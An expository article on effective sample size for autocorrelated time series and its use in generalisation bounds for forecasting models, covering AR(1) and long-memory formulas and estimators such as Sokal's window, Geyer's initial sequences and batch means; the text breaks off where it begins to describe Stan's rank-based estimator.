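# Effective sample size for autocorrelated time series and its use in generalisation bounds for forecasting models

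## Forecasting from one series: windows, dependence and error bounds

The effective sample size, n_eff, of a set of dependent observations is the number of independent observations that would estimate a given quantity with the same precision. Measurements taken close together in time are usually similar. Electricity demand at noon, for example, is close to demand at eleven, so a thousand hourly readings estimate average demand less precisely than a thousand independent readings would. If n is the nominal sample size, the actual number of observations, then n_eff is usually smaller than n, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

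Forecasters often have only one history to learn from. A central bank, for example, has one record of its country's interest rates and cannot run an experiment to produce another. Yet most of classical learning theory, which relates a model's error on past data to its error on new data, assumes independent observations, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

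### From one series to many examples

To train a model on one series, practitioners cut it into overlapping windows of q + H consecutive values. In each window, the first q values are the input and the remaining H are the target the model has to forecast, where q is the context length and H is the horizon. The stride is the step between the starts of successive windows, and is usually 1.

Take the ten values 12, 14, 13, 15, 17, 16, 18, 17, 15, 16, with q = 3 and H = 2:

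| Window | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 14, 13 | 15, 17 |
| 2 | 14, 13, 15 | 17, 16 |
| 3 | 13, 15, 17 | 16, 18 |
| 4 | 15, 17, 16 | 18, 17 |
| 5 | 17, 16, 18 | 17, 15 |
| 6 | 16, 18, 17 | 15, 16 |

Ten values give six examples. In general, a series of length n gives n − q − H + 1 examples, which follows from the range of valid forecast origins in *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026). For a one-step forecast (H = 1), the count is n − q. The six windows above contain thirty entries, all copies of the same ten numbers, and the fifth and sixth values of the series each appear in five of the six windows. *Multivariate time-series forecasting of ASTRI-Horn monitoring data* (2026), which applies windowing to motor readings from a telescope, describes it as a way to increase the amount of training data, but notes that the extra segments can be redundant when the windows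 are long. Strictly, windowing increases the number of examples but adds no new data.

On real benchmarks, overlapping windows far outnumber non-overlapping ones. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) lists the series researchers usually use to compare long-range forecasting models. One of them, ETTh1, has 17,420 hourly values. With a context and a horizon of 720 steps each, it would yield 15,981 windows, each sharing 1,439 of its 1,440 time steps with the next. Only twelve windows would fit without overlap. The survey calls such samples "strongly dependent". The usual mathematical set-up still treats windows as independent draws from one distribution, as *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) does while acknowledging that the underlying series is dependent.

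A longer stride stops windows from sharing values, but neighbouring values can still be similar. With a stride of five, the toy series gives two windows with no shared entries, yet the first ends with 17 and the second starts with 16. In most series, such closeness reflects autocorrelation rather than chance.

### Stationarity, autocorrelation and innovations

Almost every result about learning from one series needs some version of stationarity. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, use the strict definition, under which a stretch of any given length has the same joint probability distribution wherever it begins. Windows of the same length from March and October then have the same distribution, which justifies learning from one to predict the other. The values can still depend on one another, but the pattern of dependence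 stays constant over time.

The most common description of that pattern is the autocorrelation at lag k, the correlation between values k steps apart. At lag 0 it equals 1, since each value is paired with itself. According to Matilda, a Utrecht University website, a positive autocorrelation at lag 1 means that an unusually high value is likely to be followed by another high one. The autocorrelation function (ACF) lists these correlations for every lag.

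A simple model makes this concrete. In an AR(1) process (a first-order autoregression) each value is a fixed fraction rho of the previous value plus fresh noise:

x_{t+1} = rho · x_t + e_{t+1}

Its autocorrelation at lag k is rho to the power k. For rho = 0.8 that gives 0.8 at lag 1, 0.33 at lag 5 and 0.11 at lag 10. The noise term e_{t+1} is the innovation, the part of the new observation that nobody could have predicted from the past. With rho = 0.8, the innovation accounts for 36% of the variance of each value and the previous value accounts for the other 64%. A long record therefore contains less information than its length suggests, because observing tomorrow's value adds little if a forecaster could already largely predict it.

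### Risk, excess risk and the generalisation gap

A loss function measures the error of a forecast, for instance as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The risk of a model is its expected loss on new data from the same source. The risk depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so forecasters estimate it with the training loss, which is the average loss over the training windows. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training loss.

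Excess risk is the risk of the chosen model minus the risk of the best model in the same class, and it can be large even when the gap is zero. For example, if the data come from the AR(1) process with rho = 0.8 and innovations of variance 1, the forecast "a times the current value" has risk 1 + (a − 0.8)² × 2.78 under squared loss, where 2.78 is the variance of the series. The best choice, a = 0.8, has risk 1, and no forecast from the past can do better, because the innovation is unpredictable. Forecasting that the next value will equal the current one (a = 1) has risk 1.11, an excess of 0.11. Always forecasting the long-run mean (a = 0) has an excess of 1.78. With more data, a forecaster could estimate these risks more accurately, which would shrink the gap but would not reduce the excess risk of always using a = 1.

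### The bound for independent examples

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with a stated probability, the gap stays below a stated number. The simplest one concerns a single model that someone fixed before looking at the data. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, and the n examples are independent draws from one distribution. From here on, n counts whatever one averages over, whether values or windows. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves that for any delta between 0 and 1

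P( risk − training loss ≥ √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ) ) ≤ delta

At delta = 0.05 the square root is 0.122 for n = 100 and 0.0122 for n = 10,000, so a hundred times the data makes it ten times smaller. If a model has an average loss of 0.30 on 10,000 independent examples, its risk is below about 0.312 with 95% confidence. With only 100 examples, the bound is 0.422. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% has a smaller effect, increasing the square root at n = 10,000 only to 0.0186.

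The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, but forecasters mostly use squared error, which has no upper limit. In *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) assume limits on the forecasts and the targets and divide the loss by its largest possible value. If both lie between −3 and 3, the squared error can reach 36, so the allowance of 0.0122 becomes 0.44 in the original units. That is a loose guarantee for a series with variance 1, even with 10,000 independent examples.

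The proof uses independence in one step. The gap is an average of n terms, each equal to the risk minus one observed loss. To bound the chance that this average exceeds some level ε, the proof multiplies the sum of the terms by a positive number λ and takes the exponential. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level), it is then enough to bound the expected value of the exponential. The exponential of a sum is a product of n exponentials, and the proof replaces the expectation of this product with the product of the expectations. This step is valid when the terms are independent; without independence, Seldin writes, "the proof would break down". Each of the n expectations is at most e^(λ²/8), and choosing λ = 4ε gives the final bound e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for ε gives the square root above.

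Dependence can make the bound itself fail, as well as its proof. If we toss a fair coin once and write the result down n times, the average of the n entries is 0 or 1 however large n is, rather than approaching one half. Similarly, if we write down each of 1,000 independent losses ten times, the list has 10,000 entries but the same average as the original 1,000, so the correct allowance is 0.039, not 0.0122. Here n should clearly be replaced by n/10. The windows of a real series are neither exact copies nor independent, so the right replacement is less obvious.

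### Choosing a model from a class

The bound covers one fixed model, but a forecaster who trains a model has used the data to choose it. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the fixed-model bound is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used for both fitting and evaluation. The chosen model tends to be one whose error on that sample is lower than its true error. If the choice is among M models, requiring the bound to hold for all of them at once replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(M/delta). Neural networks and linear models with real-valued weights form infinite classes, which need another measure of size. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points to which the models in a class can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible way. If it is finite, the number of distinct labellings grows only polynomially with n, and the class behaves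 much like a finite one. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. To compute it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each example, finds the model whose outputs have the highest average alignment with those signs, and averages that alignment over many draws of the signs. With either measure, the bound takes a general form that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarises as the square root of complexity over n.

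The table gives the allowance at delta = 0.05. The last row applies the formula in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* to a linear classifier with nine inputs (VC dimension 10), such as a rule that uses the last nine values of a series to predict whether it will rise.

| Choice of model | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Any of 1,000 models | 0.223 | 0.022 |
| Any linear classifier with nine inputs | 1.88 | 0.269 |

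The loss cannot exceed 1, so an allowance above 1 guarantees nothing. If 10,000 dependent windows are equivalent to 100 independent ones, the allowance for the linear classifier rises above 1, and what was a weak guarantee no longer limits the error.

### Measuring dependence: beta-mixing

Extending such bounds to a single series requires a measure of every kind of dependence between past and future, but autocorrelation measures only linear dependence. Financial returns, for example, can have almost no autocorrelation even though their size is quite predictable, because volatile days cluster.

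The usual choice is the beta-mixing coefficient. Pick any event A that concerns the series from time t + k onwards. Compare the probability of A given the whole past up to time t with its probability when one knows nothing of that past. Take the event for which the two differ most, and average the difference over all possible pasts:

beta(k) = E[ sup_A | P(A | past up to t) − P(A) | ]

The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when the past and the future k steps on are independent. A series is beta-mixing if beta(k) falls to 0 as k grows. If someone tosses a fair coin once and records the result at every step, the series is stationary, but beta(k) is one half at every lag because a single entry reveals all later ones. Stationarity alone therefore cannot support a bound. According to *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2016), many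 standard forecasting models generate beta-mixing series, including ARMA models, which generalise the AR(1) process, and GARCH models of financial volatility.

Dependence takes longer to decay between windows than between individual values of the series, because it starts to fall only once the windows no longer share values. For one-step forecasts with a context of q values, Gahtan and Bronstein show that the dependence coefficient of the windows at any lag k above q is at most that of the raw series at lag k − q.

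It is still unclear how much of this machinery is necessary. In his annotated reading list *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009), Cosma Shalizi, one of McDonald's co-authors, suspects that many results would hold without strong mixing conditions, but admits that this is a pure hunch. Derivations of explicit rates still usually assume beta-mixing.

### What to put in place of n

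McDonald and colleagues compare n dependent but mixing points to a smaller number of independent ones. Bounds that rely on mixing usually get that number by cutting the series into nearly independent blocks and counting them. Someone estimating only the mean of the series would instead compute n_eff from the autocorrelations. Gahtan and Bronstein use both the block count and n_eff, one in their theorem and the other in their experiments, and warn that they are "related but distinct".

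The effective sample size of a series depends on what is being estimated, as an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8 shows. Its values have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, so n of them estimate the long-run mean much less precisely than n independent values would. The errors of the best one-step forecast are the innovations, which are independent, so the effective sample size for estimating that forecast's risk is n. If the noise is Gaussian, the squared errors of a forecast that always predicts the mean have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.64, and the effective sample size for estimating its risk lies between the other two.

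## The average of an autocorrelated series

The usual formula for n_eff comes from the variance of a mean. The mean of n independent observations, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If the observations are dependent, their mean is still correct on average, but its variance is usually larger.

### The variance of the mean

Take a stationary series in which every value has variance σ², and write r(k) for the autocorrelation at lag k. Two values k steps apart then have covariance σ² r(k). The mean is the sum of the values divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs, including each value paired with itself:

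Var(mean) = (σ²/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j r(|i − j|)

Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, describes the double sum as the total of all entries in the autocorrelation matrix, which has r(|i − j|) in row i and column j. The n entries on the diagonal are all 1. A series of n values contains n − k pairs at lag k, and each pair appears twice in the matrix, once in each order. So

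Var(mean) = (σ²/n²) × [ n + 2 Σ (n − k) r(k) ]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Dividing the bracket by n, and multiplying the factor in front by n, gives

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r(k) ]

Setting the right-hand side equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = n / [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r(k) ]

For four consecutive values of an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8, the autocorrelations are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the entries of the correlation matrix add up to 4 + 4.8 + 2.56 + 1.02 = 12.38. The variance of the mean is 12.38/16 = 0.77σ², compared with 0.25σ² for four independent values, and n_eff is 1.3.

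If the autocorrelations die out long before lag n, the weights 1 − k/n hardly matter and the bracket is close to tau, the integrated autocorrelation time, so n_eff is about n/tau. Fang, Cao and Skeel (2017), in *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size*, state both versions of the formula for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method whose successive draws are correlated. In that setting, tau is the number of simulation steps needed to get the equivalent of one independent draw.

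Some authors define tau differently. *Designing a Satellite Serviced Quantum Network Backbone for Concurrent Global Connectivity* (2026) sets tau to one half plus the sum of the autocorrelations and divides n by 2 tau. This gives the same n_eff, but using tau from one convention in the other's formula makes n_eff wrong by a factor of two.

The derivation also gives every value the same weight. *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards via satellite techniques* (2019), which compares atomic clocks, extends the variance formula to weighted means and warns that an "effective number" can then mislead, especially if some weights are close to zero. For example, an average of electricity demand that weights last week much more than last year has a well-defined variance, but it is unclear which n to compare it with.

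### The AR(1) process

For an AR(1) process r(k) is rho to the power k, and the sum over all positive lags is rho/(1 − rho). Therefore

tau = 1 + 2 rho/(1 − rho) = (1 + rho)/(1 − rho)

With rho = 0.8, tau is 1.8/0.2 = 9. A record of 18,000 hourly values, a little over two years, estimates the mean as precisely as 2,000 independent values would, and the standard error is three times what the formula for independent data gives.

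In short series the weights 1 − k/n do matter. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2006), in *Statistical analysis of hydroclimatic time series*, give the exact standard deviation of an AR(1) mean, and squaring it yields a factor of

(1 + rho)/(1 − rho) − 2 rho (1 − rho^n) / [ n (1 − rho)² ]

in place of tau. For rho = 0.8 and n = 100 this is 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, so n_eff is 11.6, while n/tau gives 11.1. At n = 10 the exact value is 1.8 and the approximation gives 1.1. At n = 18,000 the two differ by less than one observation.

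Tau compares the information in correlated and uncorrelated samples and is not the spacing at which values become independent. In *Specific Statistical Concepts in Climate Research*, von Storch and Zwiers (1999) blame the common name "decorrelation time" for leading people to read tau as a physical time scale. In the AR(1) example, values nine steps apart still have an autocorrelation of 0.13. Keeping only every ninth value leaves 2,000 values, equivalent to about 1,530 independent ones, whereas the full series is equivalent to 2,000. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, consider such thinning a relatively clean solution but note that it discards much of the data.

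Sampling the same period more often adds very little to n_eff. Zięba shows that if the length of the record is fixed and the autocorrelation decays exponentially in continuous time, n_eff approaches a finite limit as the number of readings grows. If the 18,000 hourly values came from such a process, taking readings every minute would give 1,080,000 values but raise n_eff only from 2,000 to about 2,008.

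The lag-1 autocorrelation alone does not determine the effective sample size. A moving average of five independent noise terms also has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, but its later autocorrelations are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then zero. Its tau is 5, so 18,000 values have an effective sample size of 3,600.

If rho is negative, a high value tends to be followed by a low one, and the errors partly cancel in the mean. With rho = −0.5, tau is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 and n_eff is 3n. Zięba mentions a more extreme case, the differences between successive values of an uncorrelated series, which have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5 and none at longer lags. The formula with weights gives n_eff = n², so a hundred differences estimate their mean as precisely as 10,000 independent values with the same variance. This happens because the differences add up to the last value of the original series minus the first. The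 formula n/tau can't be used here because tau is zero.

### A different number for the variance

If the mean of the series is known, the natural estimate of its variance is the average of the squared deviations from the mean. This is also an average, so the same formula applies, but with the autocorrelations of the squared deviations in place of those of the values.

For a Gaussian series these follow from Isserlis' theorem, which expresses the expected product of several Gaussian variables in terms of the covariances of pairs. The expected product of two squared deviations k steps apart is σ⁴ + 2σ⁴ r(k)². Subtracting σ⁴, the product of their means, leaves a covariance of 2σ⁴ r(k)². At lag 0 the covariance is 2σ⁴, so the autocorrelation of the squared deviations at lag k is r(k)². For an AR(1) process the geometric sum then gives

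tau for the variance = (1 + rho²)/(1 − rho²)

*Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) uses this factor to calculate how much data it takes to tell whether a system such as an ecosystem or a stock market is close to instability. With rho = 0.8, the factor is 1.64/0.36 = 4.56, so 18,000 values are equivalent to about 3,950 independent ones. The effective sample size is the same for estimating the risk of a forecast that always predicts the mean.

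The table shows what 18,000 values of a Gaussian AR(1) process are worth.

| rho | n_eff for the mean | n_eff for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 54,000 | 10,800 |
| 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 10,800 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 3,950 |
| 0.95 | 460 | 920 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 180 |

When the autocorrelation is strong and positive, the effective sample size for the variance is up to twice that for the mean, as Bretherton et al. (1999) note in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field*. Using 3,950 instead of 2,000 for the mean would make its standard error about 29% too small. Negative autocorrelation raises the effective sample size for the mean but lowers the one for the variance, which depends on the squared autocorrelations. At rho = −0.5, the first triples and the second falls by 40%.

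For a Gaussian AR(1) process with positive rho, the effective sample size for the mean is a safe choice for the average of any function of the current value. Fang and colleagues tested this case on a simulated series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.905. Tau is 20 for the value itself and, by their formulas, about 10 for a quadratic function and 6.7 for a cubic one. Their algorithm, which searches for the function with the longest tau, correctly picked the value itself.

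Financial returns can have a different effective sample size for their mean than for their variance. In an ARCH(1) model, a simple model of volatility clustering, the variance of each return is a constant plus a fraction of the previous squared return. The returns have no autocorrelation, so n_eff for their mean is n. But if the fraction is 0.5, the squared returns have autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their tau is 3. For 18,000 returns, n_eff for the overall variance is then 6,000.

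In practice the mean is also unknown, and measuring deviations from the sample mean makes the estimated variance too low on average. Zięba shows that the average squared deviation has expected value σ²(1 − 1/n_eff), where n_eff is the effective sample size for the mean. With 100 values and rho = 0.8, it is 8.6% too low on average, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes only about one percentage point of this error.

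The t-test for a mean involves the effective sample sizes for both the mean and the variance, since it divides the deviation of the mean by an estimated standard error. Zwiers and von Storch simulated AR(1) series for which they knew the exact n_eff of the mean, and ran the test with n_eff − 1 degrees of freedom. When n_eff was 30 or less, the test rejected true null hypotheses notably less often than the intended 5%. One likely reason is that n_eff − 1 understates the precision of the variance estimate.

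### From 1935 to 1984

Two papers from 1935 have a claim to be the starting point, and their authors' names are easy to confuse. According to Zięba, Julius Bartels, writing in German about geophysical records, already had the formula for the variance of the mean and spoke of an "equivalent number" of values. M. S. Bartlett, a British statistician, worked on a different problem, the correlation between two series. Anděl and Antoch (1998), in *On Bartlett's test for correlation between time series*, give Bartlett's result: if two independent AR(1) series have coefficients rho₁ and rho₂, one should treat their sample correlation as if it came from

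n (1 − rho₁ rho₂)/(1 + rho₁ rho₂)

independent pairs. If both coefficients are 0.9, the series have to be about 9.5 times as long as independent ones to give the same precision, a figure that *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) uses to explain spurious links between distant weather stations. If either series is pure noise, the formula gives n, however strong the autocorrelation of the other.

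Bartlett's formula is an approximation for long series. Anděl and Antoch cite a simulation with 30 pairs and both coefficients at 0.9, for which the formula gives an effective sample size of about three pairs. In the simulation, a correlation had to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas the formula gave a threshold of 0.87.

Bayley and Hammersley's 1946 paper *The Effective Number of Independent Observations in an Autocorrelated Time-Series* covers the mean and the variance. Zięba credits them with an exact expression for the precision of the variance estimate, but found that their simplified formulas were wrong by a factor of two. Later authors in meteorology, acoustics and other fields often developed the idea independently, using names such as "equivalent number of independent data" and "effective independent sample size".

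In 1984, when several definitions were already in use, Thiébaux and Zwiers warned climate researchers that the equivalent sample size is "not uniquely defined". Zwiers repeated the warning with von Storch nine years later. Their argument starts from the general form of a test statistic, which is a difference between two samples divided by its standard error. The correction for dependence follows from the standard error, so it changes with the kind of difference being tested, and no single number of effectively independent observations applies to every test. Bretherton et al. distinguish an effective sample size "of order 1" for means from one "of order 2" for variances and correlations. Neither covers the lag-1 autocorrelation or the coefficients of a fitted forecasting rule, which have their own effective sample sizes.

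### Long memory

Tau is finite only if the autocorrelations have a finite sum. They do in an AR(1) process, where they shrink by a constant factor at each lag. In a long-memory series they shrink only as a power of the lag, k^(2H−2), where H, the Hurst exponent, lies between 0.5 and 1. Their sum then grows without limit as lags are added, even though the individual terms become small. For H = 0.8 in the standard model, the autocorrelation is about 0.08 at lag 100 and 0.03 at lag 1,000.

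The variance of the sum of n values grows in proportion to n when the autocovariances are summable. With long memory it grows as n^(2H), a standard result that *Convergence of long-memory discrete k-th order Volterra processes* (2014) states. Dividing by n² shows that the variance of the mean falls only as n^(2H−2). In the standard model, as Koutsoyiannis and Montanari explain, the standard deviation of the mean is exactly σ/n^(1−H), which gives

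n_eff = n^(2−2H)

With H = 0.8, 18,000 values have an n_eff of 18,000^0.4, or about 50. Ten times as much data would raise this only to about 126. The lag-1 autocorrelation of this series is only 0.52, and 18,000 values from an AR(1) process with the same lag-1 autocorrelation would have an n_eff of about 5,750.

The result is also very sensitive to H. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari studied 150 annual temperatures for the Northern Hemisphere, from 1856 to 2005. These are equivalent to 7.4 independent values if H is 0.8, but only 2.7 if H is 0.9. The three methods they compared all gave high but different estimates of H. They conclude that statistics alone cannot establish whether a climate record has long memory. A steady trend makes this harder, because it also raises the estimate of H.

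Long memory can reduce the effective sample size much more for the mean than for the variance. In a Gaussian series the squared deviations have autocorrelations r(k)², which fall as k^(4H−4). Their sum is finite if H is below 0.75, so a long-memory series in that range has a finite tau for its variance but not for its mean. With H = 0.7 and a known mean, 18,000 values are worth about 360 for the mean and about 10,000 for the variance. *How the instability of ranks under long memory affects large-sample inference* (2016) argues that the larger figure depends on an idealised model, and that under small perturbations of that model the error of the sample variance shrinks only as n^(H−1), the same slow rate as the error of the mean.

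## Estimating effective sample size from one record of 1,000 points

The formulas for n_eff use the true autocorrelations, but an analyst must estimate them from a record. Suppose the record has 1,000 values from an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8. Tau is then 9 and n_eff for the mean is about 111, though the analyst knows neither number. Applying an estimator to the true autocorrelations gives roughly its average result, and estimates from single records scatter around that value.

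### The sum over all lags

To compute the sample autocorrelation at lag k, one multiplies each value's deviation from the sample mean by the deviation k steps later, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared deviations. Estimating tau as 1 plus twice the sum of these autocorrelations over all lags from 1 to n − 1 always gives zero, which would make n_eff infinite.

For example, the values 1, 2 and 6 have deviations −2, −1 and 3, whose squares add up to 14. The products at lag 1 add up to −1 and the one at lag 2 is −6, so the two sample autocorrelations are −1/14 and −6/14, and their sum is −1/2. The same happens in any record, because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. Squaring that sum and dividing by the sum of squares gives

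0 = 1 + 2 Σ r̂(k)

where r̂(k) is the sample autocorrelation at lag k. Hassani (2010), in *A note on the sum of the sample autocorrelation function*, warns that diagnostic checks can be quite misleading if they treat the sample autocorrelations as independent. The full sum also cannot reveal long memory, as *The sample autocorrelation function and the detection of long-memory processes* (2012) points out, since it is −1/2 even when the true sum is infinite.

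In the example, the true autocorrelation at lag 12 is 0.07, about the same as the random error of a sample autocorrelation from 1,000 values. At longer lags the true autocorrelation keeps shrinking but the random error does not, so usable estimators drop or shrink those terms.

### The lag-one plug-in

The simplest estimator assumes that the series is an AR(1) process and puts the first sample autocorrelation into the AR(1) formula:

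tau = (1 + r̂(1))/(1 − r̂(1))

In the example, r̂(1) has a standard error of 0.019, so most records give a value between about 0.78 and 0.82 and a tau between about 8 and 10. The method is precise when the assumption holds.

The Python package climpred, for checking climate forecasts, estimates effective sample size by putting the lag-one autocorrelations of the forecasts and the observations into Bartlett's formula for the correlation between two series. In an example in its documentation, a set of ocean temperature forecasts with 64 start dates has an effective sample size of 5 at the shortest lead time and 3 from the third lead time onwards.

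The plug-in fails if the series is not close to AR(1). Suppose a slowly varying temperature follows an AR(1) process with rho = 0.95, and a poor thermometer adds white noise (independent errors) with the same variance as the temperature. The noise halves the autocorrelation at every lag k ≥ 1, to 0.5 × 0.95^k. At lag 1 this is 0.475, so the plug-in gives a tau of 2.8, but the true tau is 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 19 = 20. For 1,000 readings the plug-in gives an n_eff of 356 instead of 50, which makes the standard error of the mean 2.7 times too small. A longer record would not help, because the estimate converges to 2.8. A quick check is the autocorrelation at lag 2, which would be 0.475² = 0.23 for an AR(1) process but is 0.45 for this series.

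A natural fix is to fit an autoregression with more lags. Thompson (2010), in *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time*, chooses the number of lags with the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of coefficients, and computes tau from the fitted coefficients. For the thermometer series, two lags raise the estimate of tau only to 5.1, and it approaches 20 slowly with more lags.

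### Sokal's self-consistent window

Other estimators add up the sample autocorrelations themselves, but only up to some lag M. The physicist Alan Sokal proposed a rule for choosing M that needs no model:

1. Start with M = 1.
2. Compute tau(M) = 1 + 2 × the sum of r̂(1) to r̂(M).
3. Stop if M is at least c times tau(M), where c is usually about 5. Otherwise increase M by one and repeat step 2.

Physicists often use half of tau, as Wolff's *Monte Carlo errors with less errors* does. With c = 5, the window in the example then ends at lag 23. *Autocorrelation analysis & convergence*, a tutorial for the Python sampling package emcee, multiplies the full tau by 5, so its window ends at lag 45. Both windows are long enough, since stopping at lag 23 loses only 0.5% of tau.

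The cost of a long window is noise. Wolff gives an approximation, due to Neal Madras and Sokal, for the estimated long-run variance, which is the variance of one observation multiplied by tau. Its relative standard error is

√( 2(2M + 1)/n )

The relative standard error is 31% for M = 23 and 43% for M = 45. Wolff's formula for tau itself gives 28% at M = 23, so one standard error either side of the estimate spans 6.5 to 11.5 for tau, or 87 to 153 for n_eff.

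Wolff chooses M, the lag at which the window ends, to minimise the sum of the truncation error, which falls exponentially with M, and the noise, which grows with the square root of M. With his default settings, the window in the example ends at lag 21. In a simulated test with 8,000 values, he obtained a tau of 14.6 ± 1.5, where the true value was 15.8. *Global Analysis of Nuclear Parton Distribution Functions using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the method.

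A weak but persistent component can make Sokal's rule stop much too early. Suppose 10% of the variance comes from an AR(1) process with rho = 0.99 and the rest is white noise. Tau is 20.8, but after five lags the sum has only reached 1.97, and the rule with the physicists' convention stops there. With emcee's wider window it stops at lag 33 and gives 6.6, still only about a third of the true value. Wolff advises plotting tau(M) against M and checking by eye that the curve has levelled off around the chosen window. In this example the curve would still be rising steeply there.

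How long a record needs to be depends on whether there are similar records to average with it. According to emcee's tutorial, Sokal found that the rule works well for records longer than 1,000 tau, whereas emcee's developers distrust estimates from records shorter than 50 tau. emcee's *Autocorrelation Analysis* lists c = 5 and the limit of 50 as defaults. The lower limit makes sense for emcee because it runs many simulations in parallel and can average their autocorrelations. With a single record of 50 tau, the five-tau window leaves a standard error of about 60% in the estimate of tau. The example record is 111 tau long.

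### Geyer's initial sequences

Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used a property of reversible Markov chains, which behave the same way statistically when run backwards. The autocorrelations of such a chain can be negative, but if one adds them in neighbouring pairs, starting with lags 0 and 1, the true sums are positive and decreasing. A sum that turns negative must therefore be noise. This gives the following algorithm:

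1. Compute the pairs P₀ = 1 + r̂(1), P₁ = r̂(2) + r̂(3), P₂ = r̂(4) + r̂(5) and so on.
2. Keep the pairs before the first one that is not positive. This is the initial positive sequence.
3. Replace any pair that is larger than an earlier one with the smallest earlier pair. This is the initial monotone sequence.
4. Compute tau = 2 × (the sum of the remaining pairs) − 1.

The rule has no tuning parameters, and it suits the example because a Gaussian AR(1) process is reversible. By lag 12 a pair is about as large as its random error, so the sum often stops soon after. In theory these estimators err on the safe side, because the probability of underestimating the long-run variance by any fixed amount goes to zero as the record grows.

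Estimates of the long-run variance can still be too low in a short record. Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC* simulates 10,000 values of an AR(1) process with rho = 0.99, which are worth about 50 independent ones. The initial convex sequence, a refined estimator, gave a long-run variance of 7,468, while the true value is 10,000.

The initial sequence method can fail if the series is not reversible. Thompson tested it on an AR(2) process that oscillates with a period of about 60 steps. Positive and negative stretches of its ACF nearly cancel, so tau is only about 2. The method stops at the first negative stretch, near lag 16, and gives a tau of about 20, an error that more data would not correct.

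### Bartlett weights and batch means

Instead of cutting the sum off sharply, one can reduce the weights gradually. Bartlett's weights are 1 − k/b for lags k below a limit b, and zero beyond it:

tau = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/b) r̂(k)

Econometricians know this as the Newey–West estimator. The weights reduce the noise but also shrink real autocorrelations at short lags. For an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8, the average estimate is about 9 − 40/b when b is well above 10. With b = 31, roughly the square root of n, this gives 7.7 and an n_eff of 130. With b = 10, the cube root of n, the exact average is 5.4, which gives an apparent n_eff of 184.

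Batch means give almost the same result without computing any autocorrelations. The long-run variance is estimated by cutting the record into consecutive batches of length b, averaging each, and multiplying the variance of these averages by b. Dividing this estimate by the variance of single values gives tau. Geyer recommends 20 to 30 batches. In the example, 20 batches of 50 give a tau of 8.2 on average, with a standard error of about 32% for the long-run variance. Batches that are too short miss most of the dependence. In Geyer's simulation with rho = 0.99, batches of 50 gave a long-run variance of 2,029, a fifth of the true value, while his t-test on 20 batches of 500 implies about 5,900.

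The batches can also overlap. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia (2024), in *Implementing MCMC*, note that overlap leaves the bias the same, but the variance is 1.5 times higher without it. The overlapping estimate is nearly identical to the Bartlett-weighted sum.

The bias is almost proportional to 1/b, so combining two estimates with different b can cancel it. The simplest such correction, which Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia call a zero lugsail, is twice the estimate for b minus the estimate for b/2. In the example, b = 31 and b = 15 give 2 × 7.71 − 6.43 = 8.99, which is almost exactly right. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia report a recommendation to use this version if the lag-one autocorrelation is below 0.7 and progressively stronger corrections above that. With rho = 0.8, the recommended correction gives 9.4, a slight overestimate. Correcting the bias this way also makes the estimate noisier.

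| Estimator | Setting | Average tau | n_eff | Standard error of long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-one plug-in | none | 9.0 | 111 | 20% |
| Sum cut off sharply | 23 lags | 9.0 | 112 | 31% |
| Sum cut off sharply | 45 lags | 9.0 | 111 | 43% |
| Bartlett weights | b = 31 | 7.7 | 130 | 20% |
| Bartlett weights, zero lugsail | b = 31 | 9.0 | 111 | 29% |
| Batch means | 20 batches of 50 | 8.2 | 122 | 32% |

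The plug-in estimator does best here because the series is AR(1). The figures exclude the effect of estimating the mean, which would lower most of the averages by a few per cent.

### The rank-based estimator in Stan

Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, uses an algorithm from Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*. They designed it for several simulated chains, but it also works on one record:

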